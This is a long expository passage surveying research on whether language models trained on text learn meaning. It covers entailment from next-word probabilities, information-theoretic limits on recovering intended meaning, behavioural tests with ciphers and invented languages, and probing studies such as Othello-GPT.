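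Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages. They expect English to be harder to emulate than code, because the meaning of a word such as "that" can depend on things outside the text. However, their definition of emulation allows no mistakes, and even people who understand a language make some.

Transparency seems to matter for real networks. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on expressions from an artificial logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the models learned from the expressions alone to compare and evaluate them consistently. When the researchers removed only the transparency, the models had difficulty, and the researchers reported a parallel difficulty in natural language. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so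 the experiment is better evidence that transparency matters than that language models face a lasting limit.

### Reading entailment from probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more positive result by also using how often people write particular texts. They define the meaning of a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "Mara has two keys" entails "Mara has a key", but not the other way round.

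In the simplest version of their argument, writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose Mara is equally likely to have no key, one key or two, and the language contains only the sentences "Mara has no key", "Mara has a key" and "Mara has two keys". A writer who believes she has two keys is equally likely to write either of the last two sentences, so each ordered pair of them, including repeats, has a probability of 1/4. Averaged over all writers, "two keys" followed by "a key" has a probability of 1/12, and so does "two keys" followed by itself. "A key" followed by "two keys" also has a probability of 1/12, but "a key" followed by itself has 5/12, because writers who believe she has only one key always repeat that sentence. In general, x entails y exactly when a writer who has written x is as likely to write y next as to repeat x. Anyone who knows the right probabilities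 can therefore work out which sentences entail which without knowing what a key is.

Real writers don't choose at random. The main theorem assumes that they follow a principle of Grice's and try to be informative without wasting words. If x entails y, then adding y after x takes effort and tells the reader nothing new, which makes it exactly as pointless as writing y twice. This gives the equation

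P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop).

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen originally claimed that the equation holds if and only if x entails y. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that they later corrected this. Entailment guarantees the equation, but the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x. The probabilities average over situations, so if y is rarely true after x but very informative when it is, the two effects can cancel out.

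The cost function contains no meaning, as claim 1 says, but if writers behave as the theorem assumes, a model can reach the minimum cost only if its probabilities contain the entailments. This result is a good answer to the argument that a system trained only on form has no access to anything beyond form. It doesn't refute claim 3, because Block's lookup table would contain the same probabilities.

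The theorem also does not show that a model can learn from text what words refer to. Entailment is a relation between sentences, and if English speakers swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue", "The key is in the red box" would still entail "The key is in a box". The result therefore supports the conceptual-role theory, which holds that such relations are at least part of meaning, but gives no support to the view that meaning begins with a connection between words and things in the world.

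Actual models do not reach the minimum, and the cost function barely penalizes poor estimates of the equation's right-hand side, because people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. Counting sentences in a corpus instead would require too much text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much. Some generalization reduces the problem. In a simulated language with three possible situations, a model based on runs of three expressions separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did.

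They also prove a more general theorem that does not assume Grice's principle. A perfect model's probabilities determine any relation of meaning, provided that any difference in that relation would change the probability of some text. This condition excludes the community that Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagined, whose members write exactly what English speakers write but mean something wildly different. However, the proof gives no method for extracting the relation, and perhaps no computer program can extract it.

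### Real writers repeat themselves

Merrill, Wu and colleagues tested the equation on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. They used standard datasets of sentence pairs, which people had labeled by whether the first sentence entailed the second. From the equation they derived a score that should be near zero for entailment and higher otherwise. The scores distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance, but in the wrong direction, with entailing pairs scoring higher.

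On these collections, models that were better at predicting text also separated the pairs better. In one model the researchers tracked during training, performance rose sharply after about a billion tokens. In tests of particular constructions, pairs involving "and" or "or" matched the original theory, but pairs involving "all" and "some" showed the opposite pattern.

The researchers suspected that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. They looked for sentences that followed logically from the five sentences before them, and found that the share of such sentences ranged from 0.24 per cent on Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news. They estimated that writers who always avoided redundancy would produce only about one in 100,000. Some of the repetition is for emphasis, as when a customer complains that a beer came with a lemon in it and adds "Not an orange- a lemon."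 Other sentences sum up a review or state the conclusion of an argument.

They first tried to explain the reversal by assuming that writers repeat things in case the reader misses them, but the evidence did not fit. Their more promising suggestion is that people like to give an explanation before the conclusion that follows from it, because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. This could reverse the score, though it does not yet explain why "and" and "or" are different.

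The experiment shows that the probabilities of real models carry some information about entailment. It is weaker evidence that the models represent entailment, because a sentence that follows from another usually shares its topic and many of its words. A model sensitive only to those similarities would also tend to give the entailed sentence a high probability. The researchers compared their score with a baseline based on sentence length, which does not rule out this explanation.

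### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) treat meaning as what the speaker intends. They ask how often any system could recover that meaning from the words of an utterance alone.

Suppose there are four boxes on a table, a large and a small one in red and a large and a small one in blue, and Tom is equally likely to want any of them. He says "Pass me the red one." Someone who hears only these words is left with two equally likely boxes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Mara can see that Tom is already holding the large red box, so she knows he means the small one. With M for the meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, Cheng and Cotterell write this as

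H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows only the words. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains for someone who also knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. For Tom's request, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1. The equation is true by definition. Cheng and Cotterell also assume that the first term on the right is usually small in ordinary conversation, since people mostly understand each other.

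To get from uncertainty to a limit on performance, they use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let a decoder be any method of guessing the meaning from the words. Suppose there are k possible meanings and the decoder is wrong with probability p. Someone who knows the guess can still be uncertain about two things. One is whether the guess is right, which contributes at most

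h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The other is what the speaker did mean if the guess is wrong. This happens with probability p and leaves k − 1 possibilities, so it contributes at most p log₂(k − 1) bits. But the decoder worked out its guess from the words, and calculation cannot add information about the speaker, so the guess leaves at least as much uncertainty as the words themselves. Therefore

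H(M | U) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(k − 1).

If the words leave a lot of uncertainty, p cannot be small. The formula does not depend on the amount of training, so the limit applies even to a model trained on infinite text.

For the four boxes, H(M | U) is 1 and log₂ 3 is about 1.585. The smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is about 0.19, since h(0.19) is about 0.70 and 0.19 × 1.585 is about 0.30. The inequality therefore limits accuracy to at most about 0.81. But the best anyone can do from Tom's words alone is to pick one of the two red boxes, which is right half the time.

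The ceiling is correct but loose, because the formula uses only the number of bits, not how the probabilities are spread. A different utterance might leave one box with a probability of 0.81 and each of the other three with about 0.06. That is also 1 bit of uncertainty, but a decoder could be right 81 per cent of the time.

Cheng and Cotterell extend the theorem to meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, where a guess counts as correct if it is within a set tolerance of the meaning. They choose as many reference points as they can fit while keeping them at least twice the tolerance apart, and replace each meaning with the nearest point. They then say that a guess within the tolerance must have the same nearest point as the meaning, but it may not when the meaning is almost equally close to two points.

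A small example shows that the extended theorem is false as stated. Let meanings lie on a line from 0 to 3, with a tolerance of 0.5 and reference points at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Speakers only mean values just to the left or right of 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, and their words show which midpoint is nearby but not which side of it they mean. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which reference point is nearest, so the formula again gives a ceiling of 0.81. But a decoder that guesses the midpoint is always within the tolerance. A corrected theorem would have to allow for neighbouring points, which would raise the ceiling. The theorem for a finite set of meanings does not depend on this step and is unaffected.

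### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Cheng and Cotterell first tried the finite theorem on six artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. The languages differed in how often speakers used symbols with a fixed meaning rather than symbols that made sense only in context. Small neural networks learned to guess the meaning from the symbol. Their accuracy rose as the symbols carried more information, and always stayed below the theorem's upper limit. Since the theorem has a proof, the experiment only checked the calculations.

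Their first test on a natural language used subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can work out, so they might ask a friend "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The researchers used 904,996 short utterances that each contained or implied exactly one pronoun. Speakers had dropped the pronoun in 20.3 per cent of them. A decoder trained on the internal activations of six models, with 2 to 14 billion weights each, had to pick the right pronoun out of twelve from the isolated utterance.

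A simple baseline copied the pronoun if it was present and otherwise guessed "I". It was right 85 per cent of the time, and the decoders did not do much better. Cheng and Cotterell give the theoretical ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. They conclude that the utterance alone carries little information about a dropped pronoun, and suggest that viewers rely on the pictures and the social situation.

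However, they calculated the ceiling as if an utterance could take only thirteen forms, one for each of the twelve pronouns and one for a dropped pronoun. This ignores the other words in the sentence, which can be informative. For example, a question about whether someone has chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". The true ceiling for a decoder that reads the whole sentence could therefore be higher. For a decoder that sees only the thirteen forms, the figure is too high, for the same reason as with the boxes. Such a decoder can only copy the pronoun or guess the most common dropped one, so it can't do much better than the baseline. The more interesting finding is that the models gained so little from the rest of the sentence, though Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models might gain more.

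Their other test used a game in which two people saw the same three colour chips. One described a target chip, for instance as "Darkish red", and the other tried to click on it. The researchers kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The decoder received only the description and had to locate the colour in a three-dimensional space, with each dimension running from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, they calculated a ceiling of 0.70, and every model scored below it.

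That ceiling depends on the faulty step in the extended theorem and on an estimate of how much uncertainty the descriptions leave, which the researchers took from the errors of a trained classifier. If the classifier missed some of the information in a description, the estimate was too high and the ceiling too low. The comparison with the human listeners is also uneven, because they had only three chips to choose from and could not have identified the exact shade from a description like "Darkish red" alone.

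### Earlier conversation counts as context

In Cheng and Cotterell's model, the context is everything apart from the current utterance, including what people said earlier in the conversation. Text can therefore remove some of the uncertainty that "only context" can remove. If the line before the question about chewing gum is "I had garlic for lunch", a system that reads both lines has a better chance of supplying the pronoun. A deployed chatbot normally reads the whole conversation, so Fano's inequality applies to it with the conversation in place of the single utterance. This usually leaves less uncertainty and so raises the ceiling on accuracy. Cheng and Cotterell leave added context to later work. Their conclusion that systems trained only on text have provably impoverished representations of intended meaning holds only for systems that receive an utterance by itself.

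The same limit applies to a human reader who gets only the isolated text. A native speaker of Mandarin who reads "Have chewing gum?" on a scrap of paper can't tell whom the question is about, despite a lifetime of experience with the language and the world. Training on images would help her or a machine only if the images were available when the question came up. Three of the six models in the experiments had learned from images as well as text, but they too received only text during the tests. The theorem measures only what is missing from a message, so it gives no reason to think that a system that learned from text understands a message less well than one that learned by living in the world.

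It does describe precisely the disadvantage of a model that receives only Mara's "Not that one" and can't see the boxes. How much this matters depends on how often people leave the relevant facts out of the text altogether. One could measure that with the subtitles by giving the decoder the preceding lines and counting how many more of the dropped pronouns it recovers.

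## Behavioural tests that set meaning against word statistics

If a language model reads the story about Mara and Tom and answers that the key is in the red box, it may have worked out where the key is. The story may also have been in its training data, or the model may have copied the colour that came after "moves the key to the". Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on some occasion. Millière and Buckner point out that performance is fallible evidence of competence, and that a system can succeed without the competence being tested or fail despite having it.

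A good score can come from contamination, when the test questions or close copies of them are in the training text. It can also come from surface cues that happen to correlate with the right answers. Testers check for both by writing new questions and by changing details that should not affect the answer.

Poor scores are also easy to misread. Millière and Buckner describe experiments that trained transformers on a restricted set of sentences and then tested them on new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. The models failed almost completely, which seemed to show that they could not learn rules for combining phrases. Later researchers argued that the models had picked up accidental patterns in the training examples, such as a structure that always appeared in the same position. When they removed those patterns without changing the meaning of the examples, the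 scores improved significantly.

Rare words cause a similar problem. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that base models judge grammar less accurately when the words are rare. The passive was among the constructions with the largest drops. In one test of it, the average accuracy of six base models on yes/no questions fell from 91 per cent with common words to 76 per cent with very rare ones. But a model has to know that "smile" takes no object to reject "The guest was smiled by the butler". A model that fails with a rare verb may know how the passive works but not know the verb, and *FreqBLiMP* warns against reading the drop purely as a loss of abstract grammatical knowledge.

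The most informative tests are therefore those in which the likely answer and the right answer differ.

### Ciphers and unlikely sentences

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "key" becomes "lfz". Decoding takes the same procedure whatever the shift and whatever the message. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, nevertheless predicted that language models would decode a message better if the answer was a likely piece of English. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule:

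P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second how probable that answer is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, only one candidate fits, so the second factor makes no difference. But suppose a model knows the cipher imperfectly, so that by its reckoning the correct sentence fits the message 20 times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as probable in ordinary English, it comes out five times as probable overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

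"Embers of Autoregression" reports a test of how well the June 2023 version of GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The likely sentences came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some words gave less likely sentences, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling those gave the least likely, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

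The size of the shift mattered even more. On likely sentences, GPT-4 was right 82 per cent of the time with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. The three most common shifts on the web are 1, the usual textbook example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on all the others. When decoding a shift of 12, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

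The study's best control used sorting. GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which appears far less often on web pages. Sorting backwards does not seem to be the difficulty in itself, since GPT-4 scored 82 per cent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, and both directions are about equally common on the web.

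Someone who understands how to undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2, so GPT-4 evidently wasn't applying a general procedure when it answered directly. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They mostly used simple prompts that did not ask the models to work step by step. The preference for likely answers is more closely connected with the prediction objective than the difficulty with a shift of 2 is. A system trained on the same text with some other cost function would also have had little practice with that shift, and most people recite the alphabet better forwards than backwards.

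GPT-4 also decoded some shuffled sentences correctly, including "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Guessing a likely sentence would not produce that answer. GPT-4 may have relied partly on memorized coded words, such as "gur" for "the", but a preference for probable English would have worked against every one of its correct answers.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, a September 2024 model that OpenAI had trained with rewards to work through problems in steps. It did much better on rare tasks. GPT-4 had formed 76 per cent of acronyms correctly from the first letters of a list of words and 3 per cent from the second letters, whereas o1-preview scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. But its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. When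 the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", the model again sorted more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Even where it did equally well on the common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes produced far more intermediate text for the rare one.

These figures are two and three years old, so they don't show how accurately current systems decode ciphers. A system that writes and runs a short decoding program can also avoid the problem, because the program works the same way on every sentence. The newest evidence is narrower. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Each model favoured some shifts even though no answer was better than any other, which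 suggests built-in preferences but doesn't measure ability.

### Languages that nobody has written

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to models, without giving examples, and checked whether the models could write text that anyone who didn't know the rules would be very unlikely to produce. They argue against what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, the claim that word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns explain everything a model does. That claim is stronger than the wording of the 2021 paper.

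They ran each task 50 times with GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 (with and without step-by-step reasoning), the openly documented OLMo 2, and the Llama 3 base model. A search for 19 characteristic strings in eight collections of training text found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

Their first group of tasks tests whether models do more than repeat symbols they have seen in the prompt. One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for an ordinary English story. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeated the prompt, both stories would contain many of the pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 57 per cent of all letter pairs in the new language and 0.2 per cent in the English story. Qwen3 with reasoning and OLMo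 2 also showed large differences. The base model used almost no rare pairs in either set of stories, and the difference between the sets was not statistically reliable.

The second group asked for an extra, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". When a stricter version added that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, all the models chose less closely related verbs, as measured by the similarity of the two words' vectors. This goes against the usual pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs tend to be related. A learned map of word associations would be enough to find a distant verb, but the model has to use the instruction to determine that it should choose a distant verb instead of a close one.

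The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In the first language, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so copying the endings would get every tense wrong. About fifteen such rules applied at once. Another version had about seventeen rules and required answers in digits and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt.

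All the models' answers to the first version were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. That is a weak test, because an answer that copied the endings unchanged would also share many characters with the correct translation. The version with digits is a better test. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in short runs of characters, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.06, while OLMo 2 and the Llama base model had 0. Qwen3 with reasoning also got every character right in some translations. It is very hard to see how word co-occurrence alone could produce these translations, so they are good evidence against the strong hypothesis as a claim about all language models.

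Zimmerman and colleagues admit that when a model fails their tests, they cannot tell whether it has no representation of the rule or has one but cannot produce the required form. A success is evidence that the model represents something abstract, but it does not identify the mechanism. The researchers also do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do.

They are less careful when they say that the strong hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs". The Llama model was the only one tested that had no post-training. Its extra verbs moved in the requested direction, and its translations in ordinary letters beat random strings, but its results were the weakest overall, and its translation into digits showed no measurable sign of following the rules. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what finished systems can do than of what models learn from prediction alone.

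### Meaning that speakers leave unsaid

In ordinary conversation, too, people often mean things they don't state. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and you answer "I wore gloves", you mean no without saying so. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted when using a sentence. Both "Tom has stopped borrowing the key" and "Tom hasn't stopped borrowing the key" presuppose that he used to borrow it.

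The exchange about fingerprints comes from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, in which Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2023) asked models whether such indirect answers meant yes or no. People were right about 86 per cent of the time. Base models did a little better than guessing, while models trained on individual instructions and answers did much better. GPT-4 reached the human average when it received worked examples and reasoned in steps.

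Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) also tested presupposition in *PUB*, a set of fourteen tasks on which they compared nine models with people. Among smaller models, the versions trained to follow instructions or to chat did clearly better than the base versions, but among larger models the base versions did about as well. People did better than all the models and were more consistent from task to task.

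The two studies disagree about large base models. One possible reason is that a base model has the information needed to answer but doesn't treat the prompt as a yes-or-no question. Post-training could then improve the score without teaching the model anything new about indirect answers. All the models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap between models and people may well have changed since.

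A model could also answer a yes/no question correctly through word association, since "gloves" and "no fingerprints" occur together in many crime stories. A better test would add an answer such as "I took my gloves off at the safe", which has the same key word but the opposite meaning. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023) did something comparable in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. They gave people and models short scenes with several possible interpretations, including literal readings and wrong options designed to attract anyone relying on superficial cues. When the largest models were wrong, they tended to choose the literal reading, as people did. Choosing that reading misses the speaker's point but requires some understanding of what the sentence says. The models had more trouble when the point depended on someone breaking a social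 expectation, as in jokes.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind largely agree with sighted people about how animals look, except on colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) investigated how blind people learn this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. They asked twenty people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour.

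Blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, even though it was what sighted people found easiest to describe. One would expect the opposite if blind people learned about animals' appearance from descriptions like "elephants are grey". The answers suggested that blind participants had inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and from where it lives. They judged, for instance, that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. A later study by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found the same combination of missing facts and sound inferences. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they agreed with sighted people that two bananas are more likely to have the same colour than two cars are.

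Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) replied to the first study with *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, which showed that word vectors learned from text alone could partly predict how both groups had judged the animals. So a learner can get some information about appearance from the way people use words, without finding a sentence that states it.

Blind people also learn through their other senses and from living among other people, which limits what the comparison shows about learning from text alone. When they make inferences about bats, for instance, they start from mammals and birds that they may have touched or heard. A system trained only on text would have to learn about mammals and birds from text too.

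### Whether statistics explain the behaviour better

Lisa Miracchi Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, concedes that language models behave much as if they understood. As Millière and Buckner summarize her thesis, sensitivity to statistical properties explains this behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. The argument is that developers train models to exploit statistics about which words occur together, and these statistics follow meaning because people choose their words for what they mean. A model that exploits them will therefore produce sensible text whether or not meaning itself influences what it does, so on this argument the text is no reason to credit the model with understanding.

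This is an argument about the best explanation, and the cipher results are a good example of where it works. Nothing about the meaning of the task makes a shift of 2 harder than a shift of 3, but how often each shift appears on the web predicts GPT-4's scores very well.

The statistical explanation works less well for Qwen3's exact translations. Nobody had written those strings before, so statistics about the strings themselves could not have helped. Titus could answer that the model had learned more general regularities about how people carry out instructions. That is surely true, but it uses "statistical" in the wide sense, which no longer competes with an explanation based on meaning. If a model has learned to track which ending marks the past tense in a language it has just read about, it did so by statistical learning, and what it tracks is part of what the endings mean.

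Sensitivity to probability does not rule out understanding either, since people have it too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. The familiar association keeps them from noticing the false presupposition, but nobody concludes from this that they don't understand the question. Still, the size of the effect matters. A person who decoded one shift with 82 per cent accuracy and the next with 2 per cent would not seem to understand what a shift cipher is.

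Word frequency does not explain every mistake either. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied small models that gave wrong answers even though the right ones could be decoded from their activations. Removing the part of the internal state associated with word frequency corrected at most 5.4 per cent of these failures.

Titus's explanation therefore seems right for some tasks and models and wrong for others, so the tests give little support to a single verdict on all language models. They also can't determine what a model is sensitive to when it succeeds. To find out, Zimmerman and colleagues suggest looking for the abstractions directly in the models' internal states.

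## Internal representations of the situations that text describes

Before a language model gives probabilities for the next token, it calculates thousands of other numbers for each token it has read. It does this in successive steps, called layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. If a model keeps track of where Tom put the key, the location has to be somewhere in its activations. But the activations are unlabelled, and there are so many that researchers can easily find some that match whatever they are looking for. So they first have to decide what would count as representing the key's location.

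### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner illustrate the usual requirements with grammatical number. Language models usually choose "is" rather than "are" after "The key to the cabinets". Someone might explain this by claiming that a certain pattern of activations represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

The pattern must carry information about grammatical number. To check this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations for sentences already sorted into singular and plural, then test it on new sentences. A good score is not conclusive, because the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies number. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes designed to detect how a model represents truth, and that the probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training.

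The model must also use the information, since a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Researchers test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. In one experiment from 2022, erasing the information about grammatical number made a model worse at choosing the verb. A change in the expected direction is better evidence than a general decline in performance. If shifting the pattern from singular to plural turns "is" into "are" and changes nothing else in the output, that is strong evidence that the model was relying on it.

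Finally, the pattern must be able to be wrong. Philosophers often illustrate this with a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the response stood for whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never make a mistake. Most theories therefore appeal to the response's function, meaning what it is supposed to detect. Given such a standard, researchers can study a model's errors. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If a probe for the subject's number reads "plural" from the activations, and changing them to "singular" corrects the verb, then the error probably came from representing the subject as plural, not from choosing the wrong verb for a singular subject.

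### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

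In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. They gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, so that each game became a sequence of tokens. The network received no information that the tokens named squares or that the squares formed a grid. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the move that the random-game version rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

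Memorizing games does not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another version of the model without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four. This version still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compare weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26 per cent of squares when the researchers applied it to an untrained network, so most of the computation needed to work out the board from the moves must have happened in Othello-GPT rather than in the probe.

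The researchers tested whether the network used its representation of the board by changing that representation. They picked a disc in a game in progress and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the other colour, while leaving the moves in the input the same. If Othello-GPT chose its moves from the represented board, it should then have predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and it nearly always did. Over 1,000 cases, it wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. They repeated the experiment with boards that no legal game can produce, so the network could not have relied on remembered games, and the average was 0.06.

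*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes, which had failed earlier, work very well when they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Because the players alternate, a disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next, so a fixed weighted sum can't convert these labels into black and white. With the new labels, a linear probe correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer could change a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board, and this worked as well as the earlier method.

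This result also makes it less likely that the researchers had read their own idea of the board into the network, since they found a different arrangement from the one the first group had looked for. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The models had also learned very similar features.

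These experiments give stronger evidence that the network has information about the board and uses it than about errors in that information. The network's representation of a disc can certainly differ from the position that the moves have produced, and the interventions deliberately made some representations wrong. It would be useful to know whether the network's own illegal predictions also come from an incorrect representation of the board.

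### Whether a collection of local rules is a board

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board, which indicates that the network doesn't always compute the board first. This becomes more common from about the thirtieth move. They suggest that the network may use shortcuts, because near the end few empty squares are left and each is more likely to be legal. But changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

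Later research found that the network computes the board using a large collection of independent local rules rather than a single procedure. Millière and Buckner call this collection a "bag of heuristics". Some of the rules conflict, and the network combines them into a prediction that is usually right.

This is a good objection to the claim that Othello-GPT has discovered the rules of Othello. Someone who understands that trapped discs change colour can apply that rule anywhere on the board, whereas a collection of local rules may work in one corner and fail in another. The objection is weaker against the claim that the network represents the board, because a rule about when a disc changes colour is still about discs, even if it covers only three squares. In the narrow sense, "statistical patterns" would include only which moves tend to follow which others, and a network limited to those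 patterns would have no record of a disc for the researchers to change.

### The robot between commands

Bender and Koller doubted that a learner could work out what programs do by reading their code. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a version of this claim using programs that control a robot on a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training text contained five grids as they looked before and after a program had run, followed by the program. The text never gave the robot's position between commands. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

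While the model wrote a program, probes were used to predict from its activations where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The strongest probe had a combined score of 82.3 per cent, and the linear probe scored 63.2 per cent. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

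The activations might, however, have contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probes might have learned what the commands do. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, for instance so that "turn right" made the robot move forward, and calculated where the same programs would now take it. They then trained new probes to read these new positions from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones. The strongest probe's accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent and the linear probe's to 53.1 per cent.

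In a milder version that only swapped left and right, the strongest probe scored 80.6 per cent, just 1.7 points below its original score. Jin and Rinard expected a smaller drop because swapping the turns roughly mirrors the robot's path, and a probe can compute the mirrored path from the real one. Even so, a probe that scores 76.1 per cent with completely rearranged meanings must be computing much of the answer itself. The control may also be flawed, because the model's input already includes the grids that show where the robot ends up, which are more useful for following the robot under the real meanings than under invented ones.

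The experiment therefore supports the claim that the activations carry information about the robot, though less strongly than the headline score suggests. It does not test whether the model uses that information, because Jin and Rinard did not change the represented position to see whether the model would write a different program. The result is still awkward for Bender and Koller's view. They had allowed that a learner might get meaning from programs accompanied by tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret the tests, but Jin and Rinard had not equipped their model to do this.

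### Places, dates and boxes in ordinary text

Language models usually learn from text that is much less tidy than board games and robot programs. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for comparable structure in Meta's Llama 2 models. They gave the models names of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude or each person's year of death. The probes also worked on names that were not in their training set. A linear probe can learn which direction in the activations corresponds to north, but it can locate a town it wasn't trained on only if the activations contain information about where that town is.

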